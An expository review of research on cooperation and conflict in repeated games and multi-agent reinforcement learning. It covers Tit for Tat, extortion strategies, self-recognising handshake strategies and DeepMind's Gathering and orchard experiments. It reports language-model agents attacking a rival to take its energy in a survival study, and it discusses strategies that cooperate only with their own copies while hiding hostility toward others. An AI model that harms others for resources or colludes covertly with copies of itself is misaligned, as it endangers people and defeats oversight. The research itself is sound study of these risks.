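The 1/3 comes from the payoffs. A single defection gains 2 points but loses 3 if the opponent retaliates, so in a long match it brings no net gain as long as the opponent retaliates at least two times in three. Generous Tit for Tat therefore forgives as often as it can without rewarding defection. When two such players meet and one defects by accident, each retaliation has a one-in-three chance of going unanswered, so the cycle of retaliation soon ends.

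Win-stay lose-shift recovers even faster. After an accidental defection, the offender has earned T and repeats the defection, while the victim has earned S and switches to defecting. Both then earn P and switch, so cooperation resumes after a single round of mutual defection. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators. After defecting against one by accident, it earns T and keeps defecting, which stops unconditional cooperators from spreading.

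Win-stay lose-shift is vulnerable to Always Defect. It cooperates with a defector every second round, so the defector alternates between T and P. With Axelrod's usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points a round, which is what two win-stay lose-shift players each earn against each other, and the defector gets the larger payoff first. Win-stay lose-shift therefore cannot keep defectors out unless 2R exceeds T + P. Many evolutionary studies use payoffs that meet this condition, so the strategy's success in them may not carry over to Axelrod's payoffs.

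In 1991 the physicist Kristian Lindgren ran a simulation that combined mistakes with much longer runs. Arthur describes the design in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*. Every strategy played every other, the successful ones replicated, and the unsuccessful ones died. Some mutations changed a strategy's instructions, while others let it remember further back, so strategies could become more sophisticated without anyone deciding how sophisticated they should be. Lindgren let them remember up to five moves and ran the simulation for as many as 90,000 generations. Cooperation rose, collapsed and rose again, and longer memories did not end the cycles.

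The physical arrangement of the players can also matter. *Evolutionary dynamics in game-theoretic models* (1997) covers a game with a known last round, where the only equilibrium is constant defection. When the players had positions in space, evolution usually did not lead to that outcome.

### Why every equilibrium can be left

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once common, it outperforms every rare newcomer. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no such strategy, at least when players make no mistakes. For any strategy, there is another that differs from it only in situations that never arise when the two meet. For example, Tit for Tat players never defect first, so an unconditional cooperator among them behaves just as they do and earns the same. Selection cannot remove a newcomer that earns the same as everyone else, so its numbers can drift up or down by chance.

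A weaker requirement is that no rare newcomer does better than the established strategy. Infinitely many strategies meet it, including some that cooperate and some that defect. But a newcomer that does equally well can still spread by chance, and its presence can allow another newcomer to do better. Game theorists call this an indirect invasion.

The standard example uses Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate and Always Defect. In ten-round matches, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate earn 30 points against each other and against themselves. A defector earns 14 points against Tit for Tat and 5 × 10 = 50 against Always Cooperate. If unconditional cooperators have drifted to a share x of the population, a rare defector earns 14(1 − x) + 50x on average. This exceeds 30 when 36x > 16, or x > 4/9, so defectors spread above that share and die out below it. They could not have invaded a population of pure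 Tit for Tat. The threshold is the same if the match ends at random after an average of ten rounds.

Defectors can enter this population more easily than they can take it over. As they spread, unconditional cooperators disappear faster than Tit for Tat players, and the defectors run out of players to exploit. Under the replicator equation for this example, a handful of defectors entering a population with 60 percent unconditional cooperators grow to about a fifth of the population and then decline, leaving Tit for Tat in the majority. Defectors take over permanently only if the initial share of unconditional cooperators exceeds 8/9. They could do more damage in a small population or one where other strategies keep arriving.

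A population can also escape defection. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's previous move, behaves exactly like Always Defect among defectors, so it can spread by drift. A third strategy, which cooperates unconditionally for two rounds and then copies, can invade once Suspicious Tit for Tat makes up a little over a tenth of the population. It earns 27 points against Suspicious Tit for Tat, 8 against Always Defect and 30 against its own kind, while the defectors around it earn 10. This route requires much less drift than the 4/9 that defectors needed, but this compares only two particular routes, and others exist in both directions.

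In 2016 Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen proved that if the game is likely enough to continue, some sequence of newcomers, beginning with a harmless one, can lead a population away from any equilibrium. Their 2018 paper, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains how to check this in simulations. The strategies are finite state machines. Each state specifies a move and which state to enter next, depending on the opponent's move. A mutation can add a state, delete one, change a move or redirect a transition, so any machine can eventually turn into any other. The population starts as all defectors. In each generation the players meet in random pairs, and the program draws the whole next generation from them in proportion to their scores. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the probability of another round, delta, is 0.75.

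Populations of 512 and 1,024 cycled between cooperation and defection. Large populations spent nearly all their time at equilibria, as game theory predicts, but moved from one to another. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80 percent of the departures from an equilibrium with more than 500 players, and for all of them with 1,000 players. A plainly inferior strategy is less likely to spread by luck in a larger population, so most departures begin with a harmless newcomer.

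The theorem relies on exact ties between strategies, which mistakes break in practice. If players occasionally defect by accident, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate no longer behave identically, and a strategy can be evolutionarily stable. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) ask which strategies can repel any mixture of invaders up to some fixed size, no matter how patient the players are or how rare the mistakes. Always Defect cannot, and neither can Grim or any other strategy that never forgives. They prove that win-stay lose-shift can for some payoffs, but the arithmetic above rules this out for the usual ones.

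If players make no mistakes, the figures for Tit for Tat show how Always Defect fails. Tit for Tat needs 1/17 of the population to displace the defectors when delta is 0.9, but only 1/197 when delta is 0.99. As players become more patient, the share of reciprocators needed to overturn defection approaches zero.

This is the best theoretical case for expecting evolution to produce cooperation. It doesn't guarantee that cooperation will appear or last indefinitely, because a large enough group of invaders can still succeed, and Lindgren's simulations cycled even though his players made mistakes. But once errors are possible, cooperative and uncooperative equilibria are not equally fragile, although the theorem alone suggests they are.

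### Random change and deliberate choice

García and van Veelen conclude that smarter strategies would not stop the cycles. Their proof covers every deterministic strategy, including those too complicated for any computer to run. They argue that the amount of cooperation depends more on which new strategies arise, how often, and in what order than on how smart the strategies are. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) provide some support in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*. Their populations settled on cooperation or defection depending on conditions such as the mutation rate, how quickly players were replaced, and memory. Since memory is part of a player's ability, ability does matter, but it is only one influence among several.

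A capable agent, however, need not change its strategy by random mutation. The collapse in the example begins when Tit for Tat players randomly mutate into unconditional cooperators. Agents that understood why nobody was defecting could stay ready to retaliate through any number of peaceful rounds, which would keep defectors from invading. The theorem proves that a population can leave each equilibrium, but to conclude that it will, one has to assume that new strategies keep arising more or less blindly.

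This objection seems right, but it also implies that deliberation could preserve whichever equilibrium the agents started in, including mutual defection. Agents that never experiment without a reason would keep defecting, since no defector gains anything by switching to Suspicious Tit for Tat.

Deliberating agents might also give up retaliation on purpose. In a large population with changing partners, the overall share of players who would punish defectors deters defection, and one agent's readiness to punish barely affects that share. If watching for defections takes any effort, each agent does slightly better by not watching while others are cooperating. Retaliation could then decline without relying on chance, and a clever agent might notice the advantage of stopping sooner than mutation would produce the change. The incentive is different for two agents who deal only with each other,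 because one that visibly stopped retaliating would invite the other to exploit it.

So the claim that collapse is unavoidable, however smart the strategies are, holds for populations that change by blind variation and selection. It should not be extended to agents that reason about the consequences of changing. García and van Veelen's more modest claim still holds for such agents, because deliberation is also a way of arriving at new strategies, and its effect depends on what the agents consider and whom they expect to meet.

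### Extortion

The difference between adapting and reasoning also matters for a result in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012). The paper showed that one player in the repeated game can use a memory-one strategy to force the other to accept an unfair share, no matter how the other plays. This surprised game theorists, most of whom had assumed that no simple strategy could do so.

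An extortion strategy fixes a player's surplus at a chosen multiple of its opponent's, where surplus is the amount by which a player's average score exceeds P, or 1 point a round. If the multiple is three, the extorter's next move depends on its surplus from the round just played minus three times the victim's, divided by 26. The extorter's probability of cooperating next is 1 plus this number if it has just cooperated, and the number itself if it has just defected.

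| Last round | Extorter's surplus − 3 × victim's | Divided by 26 | Chance the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Only the victim defected | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Only the extorter defected | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Why does this work? Over a long match, the extorter must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take once. Write p₁ to p₄ for the probabilities in the last column, from top to bottom, and v₁ to v₄ for the shares of rounds that end in each outcome. Then, in the long run,

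(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

The victim can influence how often each outcome occurs but cannot upset this balance. The four multipliers are the numbers in the third column, so the extorter's surplus minus three times the victim's surplus must average zero. Hilbe and colleagues prove the result in essentially this way. Press and Dyson used determinants, a tool from matrix algebra, and called the wider family zero-determinant strategies. Any divisor of 13 or more, including the 26 used here, enforces the same threefold share.

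Against Always Cooperate, each round ends in either mutual cooperation or one-sided defection by the extorter. The extorter leaves mutual cooperation with probability 4/26 and returns to it with probability 7/26, so it spends 7/11 of the rounds there and 4/11 exploiting the victim. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 points a round. The victim averages 7 × 3/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, which is the intended 3-to-1 ratio.

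The victim can do no better than this. If it always defects, the extorter soon defects too and never resumes cooperating, which leaves both with 1 point. Anything in between gives the victim a smaller surplus, and the extorter still gets three times that surplus. A longer memory does not help either, because Press and Dyson prove that any result a player with a longer memory can get against a memory-one opponent, some memory-one strategy can get too. But the extorter can only demand so much, because as the multiple rises, the victim's best score falls towards 1 and its incentive to cooperate disappears.

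Other strategies in the family fix the opponent's score at any value from 1 to 3. No strategy lets a player fix its own score this way. Tit for Tat also belongs to the family, as the fair case in which the multiple is one.

Press and Dyson tested an extorter with a fixed strategy and a multiple of five against a victim that adapted by repeatedly making small changes that raised its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the victim ended up cooperating fully and scored about 1.59 points a round, compared with the extorter's 3.94. They call a player "evolutionary" if it improves its score in this way without considering that the opponent might change.

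A player that does consider this can instead refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, until the extorter offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Reasoning about the opponent in this way helps only if the extorter can still change its strategy. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and will no longer adjust it, the player that refuses only loses points. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side can convincingly commit to its strategy.

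### How extortion fares in a population

When an extorter succeeds, its copies become more common and play one another more often. Each tries to hold a surplus, meaning its score above the 1 point a round from mutual defection, three times as large as its opponent's. Two extorters can both do this only if both surpluses are zero, so each earns 1 point a round, the same as in a population of defectors. An extorter also earns only 1 point a round against Tit for Tat, which keeps the two players' scores equal, while Tit for Tat players earn 3 with one another.

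Unconditional cooperators can invade a population of threefold extorters, even though the extorters exploit them. A cooperator there earns 1.91 points, while the extorters around it earn 1. An extorter can also invade a population of unconditional cooperators, where it earns 3.73 against their 3. The two strategies score equally when extorters make up about 44 percent of the population. That mixture doesn't last if defectors appear, because Always Defect earns 1 point from extorters and 5 from unconditional cooperators, an average of about 3.2, while the players already there earn about 2.5.

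In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) study a strategy that fixes its opponent's score at 2 points a round. It beats win-stay lose-shift in every long match, averaging 2.455 points a round to its opponent's 2. But two players using it earn only 2 each, while two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each. In their calculations, the score-fixing strategy died out even when it started with 90 percent of the population. Simulations with 1,024 players showed the same trend. When they started a population with this strategy and allowed mutation, the population evolved a different strategy.

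Hilbe and colleagues let extortion strategies compete with Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and win-stay lose-shift. Extorters were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. They tie with defectors, so they can drift into a population of defectors, and win-stay lose-shift then displaces the extorters. When the researchers allowed every memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In a very small group, a player improves its own standing by lowering its rivals' payoffs, as in the tournaments that Rapoport and colleagues scored by wins.

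In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin identify a more successful branch of the same family, the generous strategies. A generous strategy accepts the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation, whereas an extorter claims the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. In all but the smallest populations, generous strategies resist replacement and can displace the uncooperative members of the family.

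All these replies to Press and Dyson assume that extorters also play against each other. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes inside them, where each player meets only members of the other group. When both evolved at a similar pace, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts evolved extortion strategies and ended up with more than 90 percent of the surplus on average. Quick adaptation raised the microbes' payoffs at first, but it also led them to give in to extortion. The conclusion that extortion does not evolve therefore applies within a single population of reasonable size, but not to a slow-changing group that deals with a fast-adapting one. The same asymmetry can arise between programs that learn at different speeds.

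### Recognising one's own kind

If a strategy's treatment of its own copies matters so much, recognising them helps. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports Moran processes for all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies from the Axelrod library. Populations had 2 to 14 players, and matches lasted 200 rounds. For each pair and population size, the simulations started with one newcomer, equal numbers of each strategy, or one remaining player of the original strategy, and each case was repeated 1,000 times.

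The best invaders and the best defenders were different strategies. The best invaders were mostly nice strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained to score points in tournaments. In populations of 14, the best of these started as a single player and took over the population 21 percent of the time on average, about three times the 7 percent expected by chance. The best defenders used a handshake to recognise their own copies. Collective Strategy, designed for evolutionary contests, held off a single invader 99.8 percent of the time. It cooperates once, defects once, and then cooperates only with opponents that did the same.

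The next best defenders were the two strategies, mentioned earlier, that had learned a handshake in training. Knight and colleagues started from general-purpose machines with 16 internal states and selected those that most often took over a population when they began with half of it. One resulting machine cooperates twice, defects once, and then keeps cooperating with opponents that have made the same moves. The other starts by cooperating and then defecting. The early defection provokes many otherwise cooperative opponents, so machines selected only for points avoid it. But it helps a strategy take over a population, because the strategy then cooperates only with copies of itself. A third machine, trained in the same way but with 1 percent noise, developed no handshake.

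Population size also mattered here. In populations of two, where a strategy only has to outscore its opponent, Always Defect ranked second and one extortion strategy 16th. In populations of 14, they ranked 101st and 145th as invaders. Generous zero-determinant strategies did better, but the best ranked only about 70th, well below what Stewart and Plotkin's result might suggest. Knight and colleagues point out that the earlier analysis assumed endless matches and drew its conclusions from memory-one strategies. Many of the 164 strategies use a much longer history of play, and no memory-one strategy reached the top five in populations of more than three.

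The handshake is the most troubling result in this literature for conflict between advanced agents. Strategies selected for taking over a population cooperated reliably within their group but were hostile to nearly everyone outside it. A high cooperation rate in a population of identical agents would not reveal this hostility, because the agents would always pass one another's handshake test.

It is less clear how long such a group could hold out. Adami and Hintze argue that the advantage of recognising one's own kind would be brief, because other strategies would evolve to imitate the signal or change their response to it. Knight and colleagues excluded mutation and never had more than two strategies in a population, so no mimic could evolve. Even so, one of the existing strategies established cooperation with a handshaking machine after about 20 rounds. Knight and colleagues also suspect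 that noise would make handshakes brittle, since a single accidental move could stop a player from recognising its own copy.

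## How the environment shapes conflict between learned agents

In the tournaments and evolutionary simulations, a player defects just by choosing D, but most real defection takes time and skill. A fishing crew that wants more than its share must find the fish, reach them first and perhaps keep rivals away, and it may fail at any of these. For *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built games in which agents had to learn such behaviour by trial and error. They then varied the environment to see when the agents would fight.

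### From single moves to learned behaviour

A sequential social dilemma unfolds over many steps. At each step, every agent sees part of its surroundings and acts according to its policy, the rule that turns what it sees into an action. In this setting, cooperation and defection are kinds of policy, and they come in degrees. Researchers therefore measure a behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

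The payoffs T, R, P and S keep their meaning, but each is now the total reward an agent can expect over a stretch of play, with later rewards discounted. R, for instance, is what each agent earns when both follow cooperative policies. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and the agents have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed or fear. Greed is a reason when T exceeds R, because an agent then earns more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it. Fear is a reason when P exceeds S, because an agent facing a defector then earns more by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear.

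| Game | T | R | P | S | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fear |

Nobody can read these payoffs directly from the rules of a complicated game, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them by experiment. They trained some agents in conditions that produced peaceful behaviour and others in conditions that produced aggression. They then drew pairs from the two groups, let each pair play one episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of the table, repeating this until the averages settled. The finished table describes a choice between following one trained policy or the other for a whole episode, although no agent makes that choice.

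### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the first of their two games, Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point, and a new one appears in its place a set number of steps after it is collected. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to remove a rival is to collect apples without competition until it returns. The researchers measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play.

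In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a wolf defects by hunting alone. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring. The input was an image of the nearby squares, and the output was a score for each of eight actions: four steps, two turns, firing the beam and standing still. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Agents chose all their actions at random at the start of training and a tenth of them by the end, and otherwise took the highest-scoring action. Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of its environment. Training in Gathering lasted 40 million time steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 time steps.

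Agents fired more often when apples were slow to return and when a removed player stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it. In Wolfpack, a larger reward for joint captures and a larger capture distance led to more joint hunting. The wolves learned either to meet first and then hunt together, or to have the first to find the prey wait for its partner.

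It may seem odd that longer removals, which make a fight costlier, led to more fighting. But the cost falls on the player who is hit, and the player who fires benefits. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose apples are so scarce that two players split them evenly, and removing one doubles what the other collects. Suppose also that hunting the rival takes 10 steps, during which the hunter collects nothing, and that the rival then stays out for 25 steps. If the hunter values each step at γ (gamma) times the one before, and the unit is what a player collects per step while sharing, then

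cost = (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) and gain = γ¹⁰(1 − γ²⁵)/(1 − γ).

| | Cost of hunting the rival | Gain from its absence |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99, the default in the DeepMind experiments, a player gains more than it loses by attacking its rival. A player with a gamma of 0.9 should not attack, and even removing the rival permanently would gain it only 3.5 units. If apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, removing the rival gains a player nothing, so no player should attack.

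### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents themselves. More patient agents, meaning those with a higher gamma, defected more in both games. For Gathering, the researchers give the same explanation as the calculation above, which is that the reward for removing a rival comes later. They do not explain the effect in Wolfpack. In Gathering, even patient agents did not learn to attack where apples were very abundant.

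This looks like the reverse of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation requires patience. The likely reason is that these agents had no memory. Tit for Tat and Grim deter defection because they respond to what the other player did earlier. A policy in Gathering chose each action from the current image alone, so an agent could not punish a rival for an attack that had left no visible trace. Without the prospect of retaliation, patience mainly raised the value of delayed gains. Systems that remember their rivals' behaviour have a reason for restraint that these agents lacked, so the result does not show that far-sighted AI systems in general will be more aggressive.

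Each agent learned from a store of its recent steps. Enlarging the store from 100,000 steps to a million reduced defection in both games. The researchers suggest that agents with more experience of each other become better at dodging the beam in Gathering and at hunting together in Wolfpack.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, because in each game they helped with the harder behaviour. Defection is harder in Gathering, where agents can pick apples peacefully with almost no attention to the other player but must aim to hit a moving rival. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder, since hunting alone is easy but coordinating with a partner is not.

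Any argument from Gathering that smarter agents fight more therefore has to account for Wolfpack too. The effect also depends on one of the behaviours being difficult for the smaller networks. Both would presumably be easy for far more capable systems, so the difference in difficulty could no longer explain which one they chose.

Most of the social dilemmas the researchers found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with Chicken and Stag Hunt at other settings. Someone who saw only a Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table would make the same prediction for both games, yet a larger network has opposite effects on cooperation in the two. The table shows what trained policies earn against each other, but not how hard each policy is to learn.

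*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) tested this more directly by turning a Stag Hunt into eight grid games of differing complexity. In a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but cooperation gives higher payoffs. As the environment became more complex, independent learners consistently settled on mutual defection, even though the cooperative equilibrium remained available.

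### A shared orchard

In Gathering, apples regrow on a fixed schedule, so agents can't use them up. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, a second DeepMind team (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) instead made regrowth depend on how many apples remained nearby. An empty spot had a 10 percent chance per step of producing a new apple if more than four others lay within two squares, 5 percent if there were three or four, and 1 percent if there were one or two. If none remained, nothing grew there until the episode ended. Each agent therefore benefits from picking quickly, even though the group does better when everyone holds back.

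The agents were deep Q-networks of the same size as before and could again fire a beam that removed anyone it hit for 25 steps. Each agent's reward gave little information about how the group was doing, so the team introduced four measures of the outcome.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples collected by the whole group per step |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means that everyone collects the same amount |
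| Sustainability | The average time in the episode at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | The average number of agents not serving a time-out |

An agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest without exhausting it. Groups went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, agents wandered, gradually learned to head for dense clusters of apples, and stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing. In the second, they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard by about the middle of each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

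After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover because the agents were fighting. They had learned to use the beam to remove a competitor temporarily and take its share when apples were scarce, and over time they did this even as apples became more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels. At any moment some agents were out of the game, so fewer were picking and the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, groups frequently exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

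The orchard survived because the agents kept removing one another, not because the group as a whole learned restraint. A researcher who recorded only the total harvest would have reported a recovery and might have called it cooperation.

Perolat and colleagues mixed trained agents that used the beam with others that did not, in every proportion, to see what incentives the agents faced. They plotted the results as a Schelling diagram, which shows the reward from each choice against the number of others making it. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent got more reward by using the beam however many others used it, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to fight. The group's average reward was highest when seven of the twelve agents did not use the beam. Some fighting helped the group by reducing the number of pickers, but the agents had an incentive to fight more than was best for the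 group.

Restraint did appear where one agent could keep the others out. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It learned to stay in a smaller area than the others, drive them away and keep the apples there growing. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map, and the armed agent collected more apples than the others. If this agent or the lone agent in the small orchard overpicked, it would have fewer apples for itself later, whereas in an open group that loss falls mostly on the other members.

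Walls had a similar effect when all twelve agents had beams. The researchers compared maps whose regions had a single entrance with maps that had more entrances or no inner walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the harvests became. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if apples were more densely packed in one region.

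### How much the designer decides

Gathering can be peaceful or violent depending on two numbers its designers chose. In the orchard, whether the apples last depends on whether the designers included a beam. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the orchard study in 2017, objected to the team's argument that the beam was more realistic than the fines used in earlier experiments with people. The reviewer thought the beam might simply be a different incentive and wanted to see how learning would differ with penalties. Because designers can get either peace or conflict by adjusting a few settings, these results don't show that AI agents are inclined towards one of them.

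The number of agents is another such setting. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in Commons Harvest, a later orchard game with a similar regrowth rule, and added players one at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the orchard productive in all five training runs. With five to seven, they quickly ate everything. An agent that picks an apple gets all of it, but the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent bears less of that loss as the group grows.

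Designers can also misjudge whether an environment is a social dilemma. In Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents, a red mushroom gives its eater 1 point and a green one gives the group 2 points to share. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Willis and colleagues found that this game isn't a social dilemma, although it looks like one. An agent that eats green mushrooms causes more green ones to grow, and it gains when others eat those, so cooperating is generally in even a selfish agent's interest. Agents that learned in the full group from the start still ate almost only red mushrooms. This looked selfish but went against their own interests, and it happened because the benefit of green mushrooms came too late for the agents to connect it with eating them.

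These experiments are informative even if nobody knows which setting best resembles the real world, because they report results across a range of settings. Leibo and colleagues varied apple scarcity and removal time together and found that agents were more aggressive when apples were scarcer and removals were longer. This pattern could be useful because people can often measure how scarce a resource is before they deploy agents that will compete for it.

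I would accept a limited form of this defence. The calculation for Gathering produces the same pattern without any learning agents, so the pattern largely follows from the payoffs. The experiment also shows that very simple learners find the advantage by themselves, and more capable reward-seeking agents in the same position presumably would too. But the position is special because an agent can remove a rival with little loss of reward, benefits from its absence and faces no later punishment. We can look at other environments to see whether the pattern holds more widely.

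### Does scarcity breed conflict elsewhere?

Scarcity and defection can reinforce each other. In *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026), cooperation restores a shared resource, and a richer resource makes cooperation more profitable. Populations that started with little cooperation and a scarce resource ended up with little cooperation and a depleted resource. Under the same rules, starting with enough of either could lead to widespread cooperation and an abundant resource. In one case the resource ran out in the first round of learning, before the agents could adjust, and it never recovered even though they later became more cooperative.

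Scarcity can also promote cooperation. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (2013) describes a model whose players cannot remember, learn or sense anything, and who meet at random in what starts out as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Limiting the resource they need to reproduce changes the payoffs, so cooperators can survive alongside defectors and sometimes dominate. The effect of scarcity therefore depends on what the scarce resource does in the game. In Gathering, scarcity makes it valuable to have a rival out of the way, whereas in this model it changes how much a player gains by exploiting others.

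Conflict can also increase when nothing is scarce. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) had 32 deep Q-learners play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. They kept the payoffs fixed and generated 100 networks of each of three types. Each agent saw only its opponent's previous move. In networks with links placed at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded about 20 percent.

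Son and colleagues explain this using gamma, the weight an agent gives to later rewards. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, so it gains less from treating a reciprocator well, much as if its gamma were lower. With their payoffs, cooperating is no longer the best reply to Tit for Tat when gamma is below 0.2. This explanation is incomplete, because defection also increased in a type of network where the average number of neighbours stayed constant and only the typical distance between agents fell. The researchers suggest that defection spreads faster when fewer steps separate the agents.

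*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) varied scarcity directly. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that had room for between one and six of them. If there was room for everyone who tried, those agents each scored a point and the others each lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed. Most of the populations used small language models to predict demand from recent rounds. In some populations, the agents also learned how far to follow or oppose that prediction. Populations that combined different models with this learning overloaded the resource more than the simplest population did when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and less when there was room for more.

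The paper's title claims more than the experiment supports. Agents in the simplest population tried to use the resource with a probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents, so the designer had built the scarcity of the resource into their rule. The other agents never learned the capacity. With room for one agent, the simplest rule produces overload in about 26 percent of rounds, while the most elaborate population overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent. But agents scored a point for holding back in every overloaded round, so those causing the overload were losing almost every time, and a better learner would probably have stopped. The overload was a coordination failure among limited learners and involved no attacks.

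Researchers have begun to vary environments on a larger scale. *SocialJax* (2025) provides nine sequential social dilemmas that run quickly on graphics chips. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends two of them with hidden rules that can be combined in tens of millions of ways. The study tested each language model on only three configurations per game, and every team exhausted the orchard in the harvesting game. This tests the models on unfamiliar rules, but three configurations are too few to show how behaviour changes with scarcity.

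Results with language models vary even when the scarcity is the same. *The Energy Society* (2026) cut the number of jobs available to a group of agents from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small ones stayed active throughout. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with little energy and no source of more. Either could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and two Gemini models from Google in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model, so the rates are imprecise. When the prompt described the situation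 as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent, although the energy supply and the available actions were the same.

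## How learning rules and training partners change the outcome

In Gathering, Wolfpack and the orchard, researchers varied the environment while the agents all learned in much the same way. Other researchers keep the game fixed and vary how the agents learn, whom they train with or what earns them reward. Their usual game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating takes 1 point from the player who cooperates and gives the other player 2, so T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

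### Why independent learners usually defect

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), pairs of independent learners started with random strategies in a long repeated game and learned to defect with high probability. Independent learners treat each other as part of the environment. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021), selfish learners tried small random changes to their strategies and kept those that raised their own payoff. About 6 percent of the 100,000 pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection.

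Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a simple account of why this happens. They describe a strategy by two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player responds to its partner. Suppose a learner cooperates in a share x of the rounds. In the long run its partner cooperates in a share q + rx, where q and r describe the partner's strategy, so the learner's average payoff is

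2(q + rx) − x = 2q + (2r − 1)x.

Cooperating more raises a learner's score only if the partner's r is above 1/2. Tit for Tat has an r of 1, so the learner gives up 1 point for each extra unit of cooperation and gets 2 back. A partner that ignores what the learner does has an r of 0, so the learner gets nothing back. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, r exceeds 1/2 only one time in eight. Most learners therefore start with a partner against whom cooperation loses points, so they learn to cooperate less.

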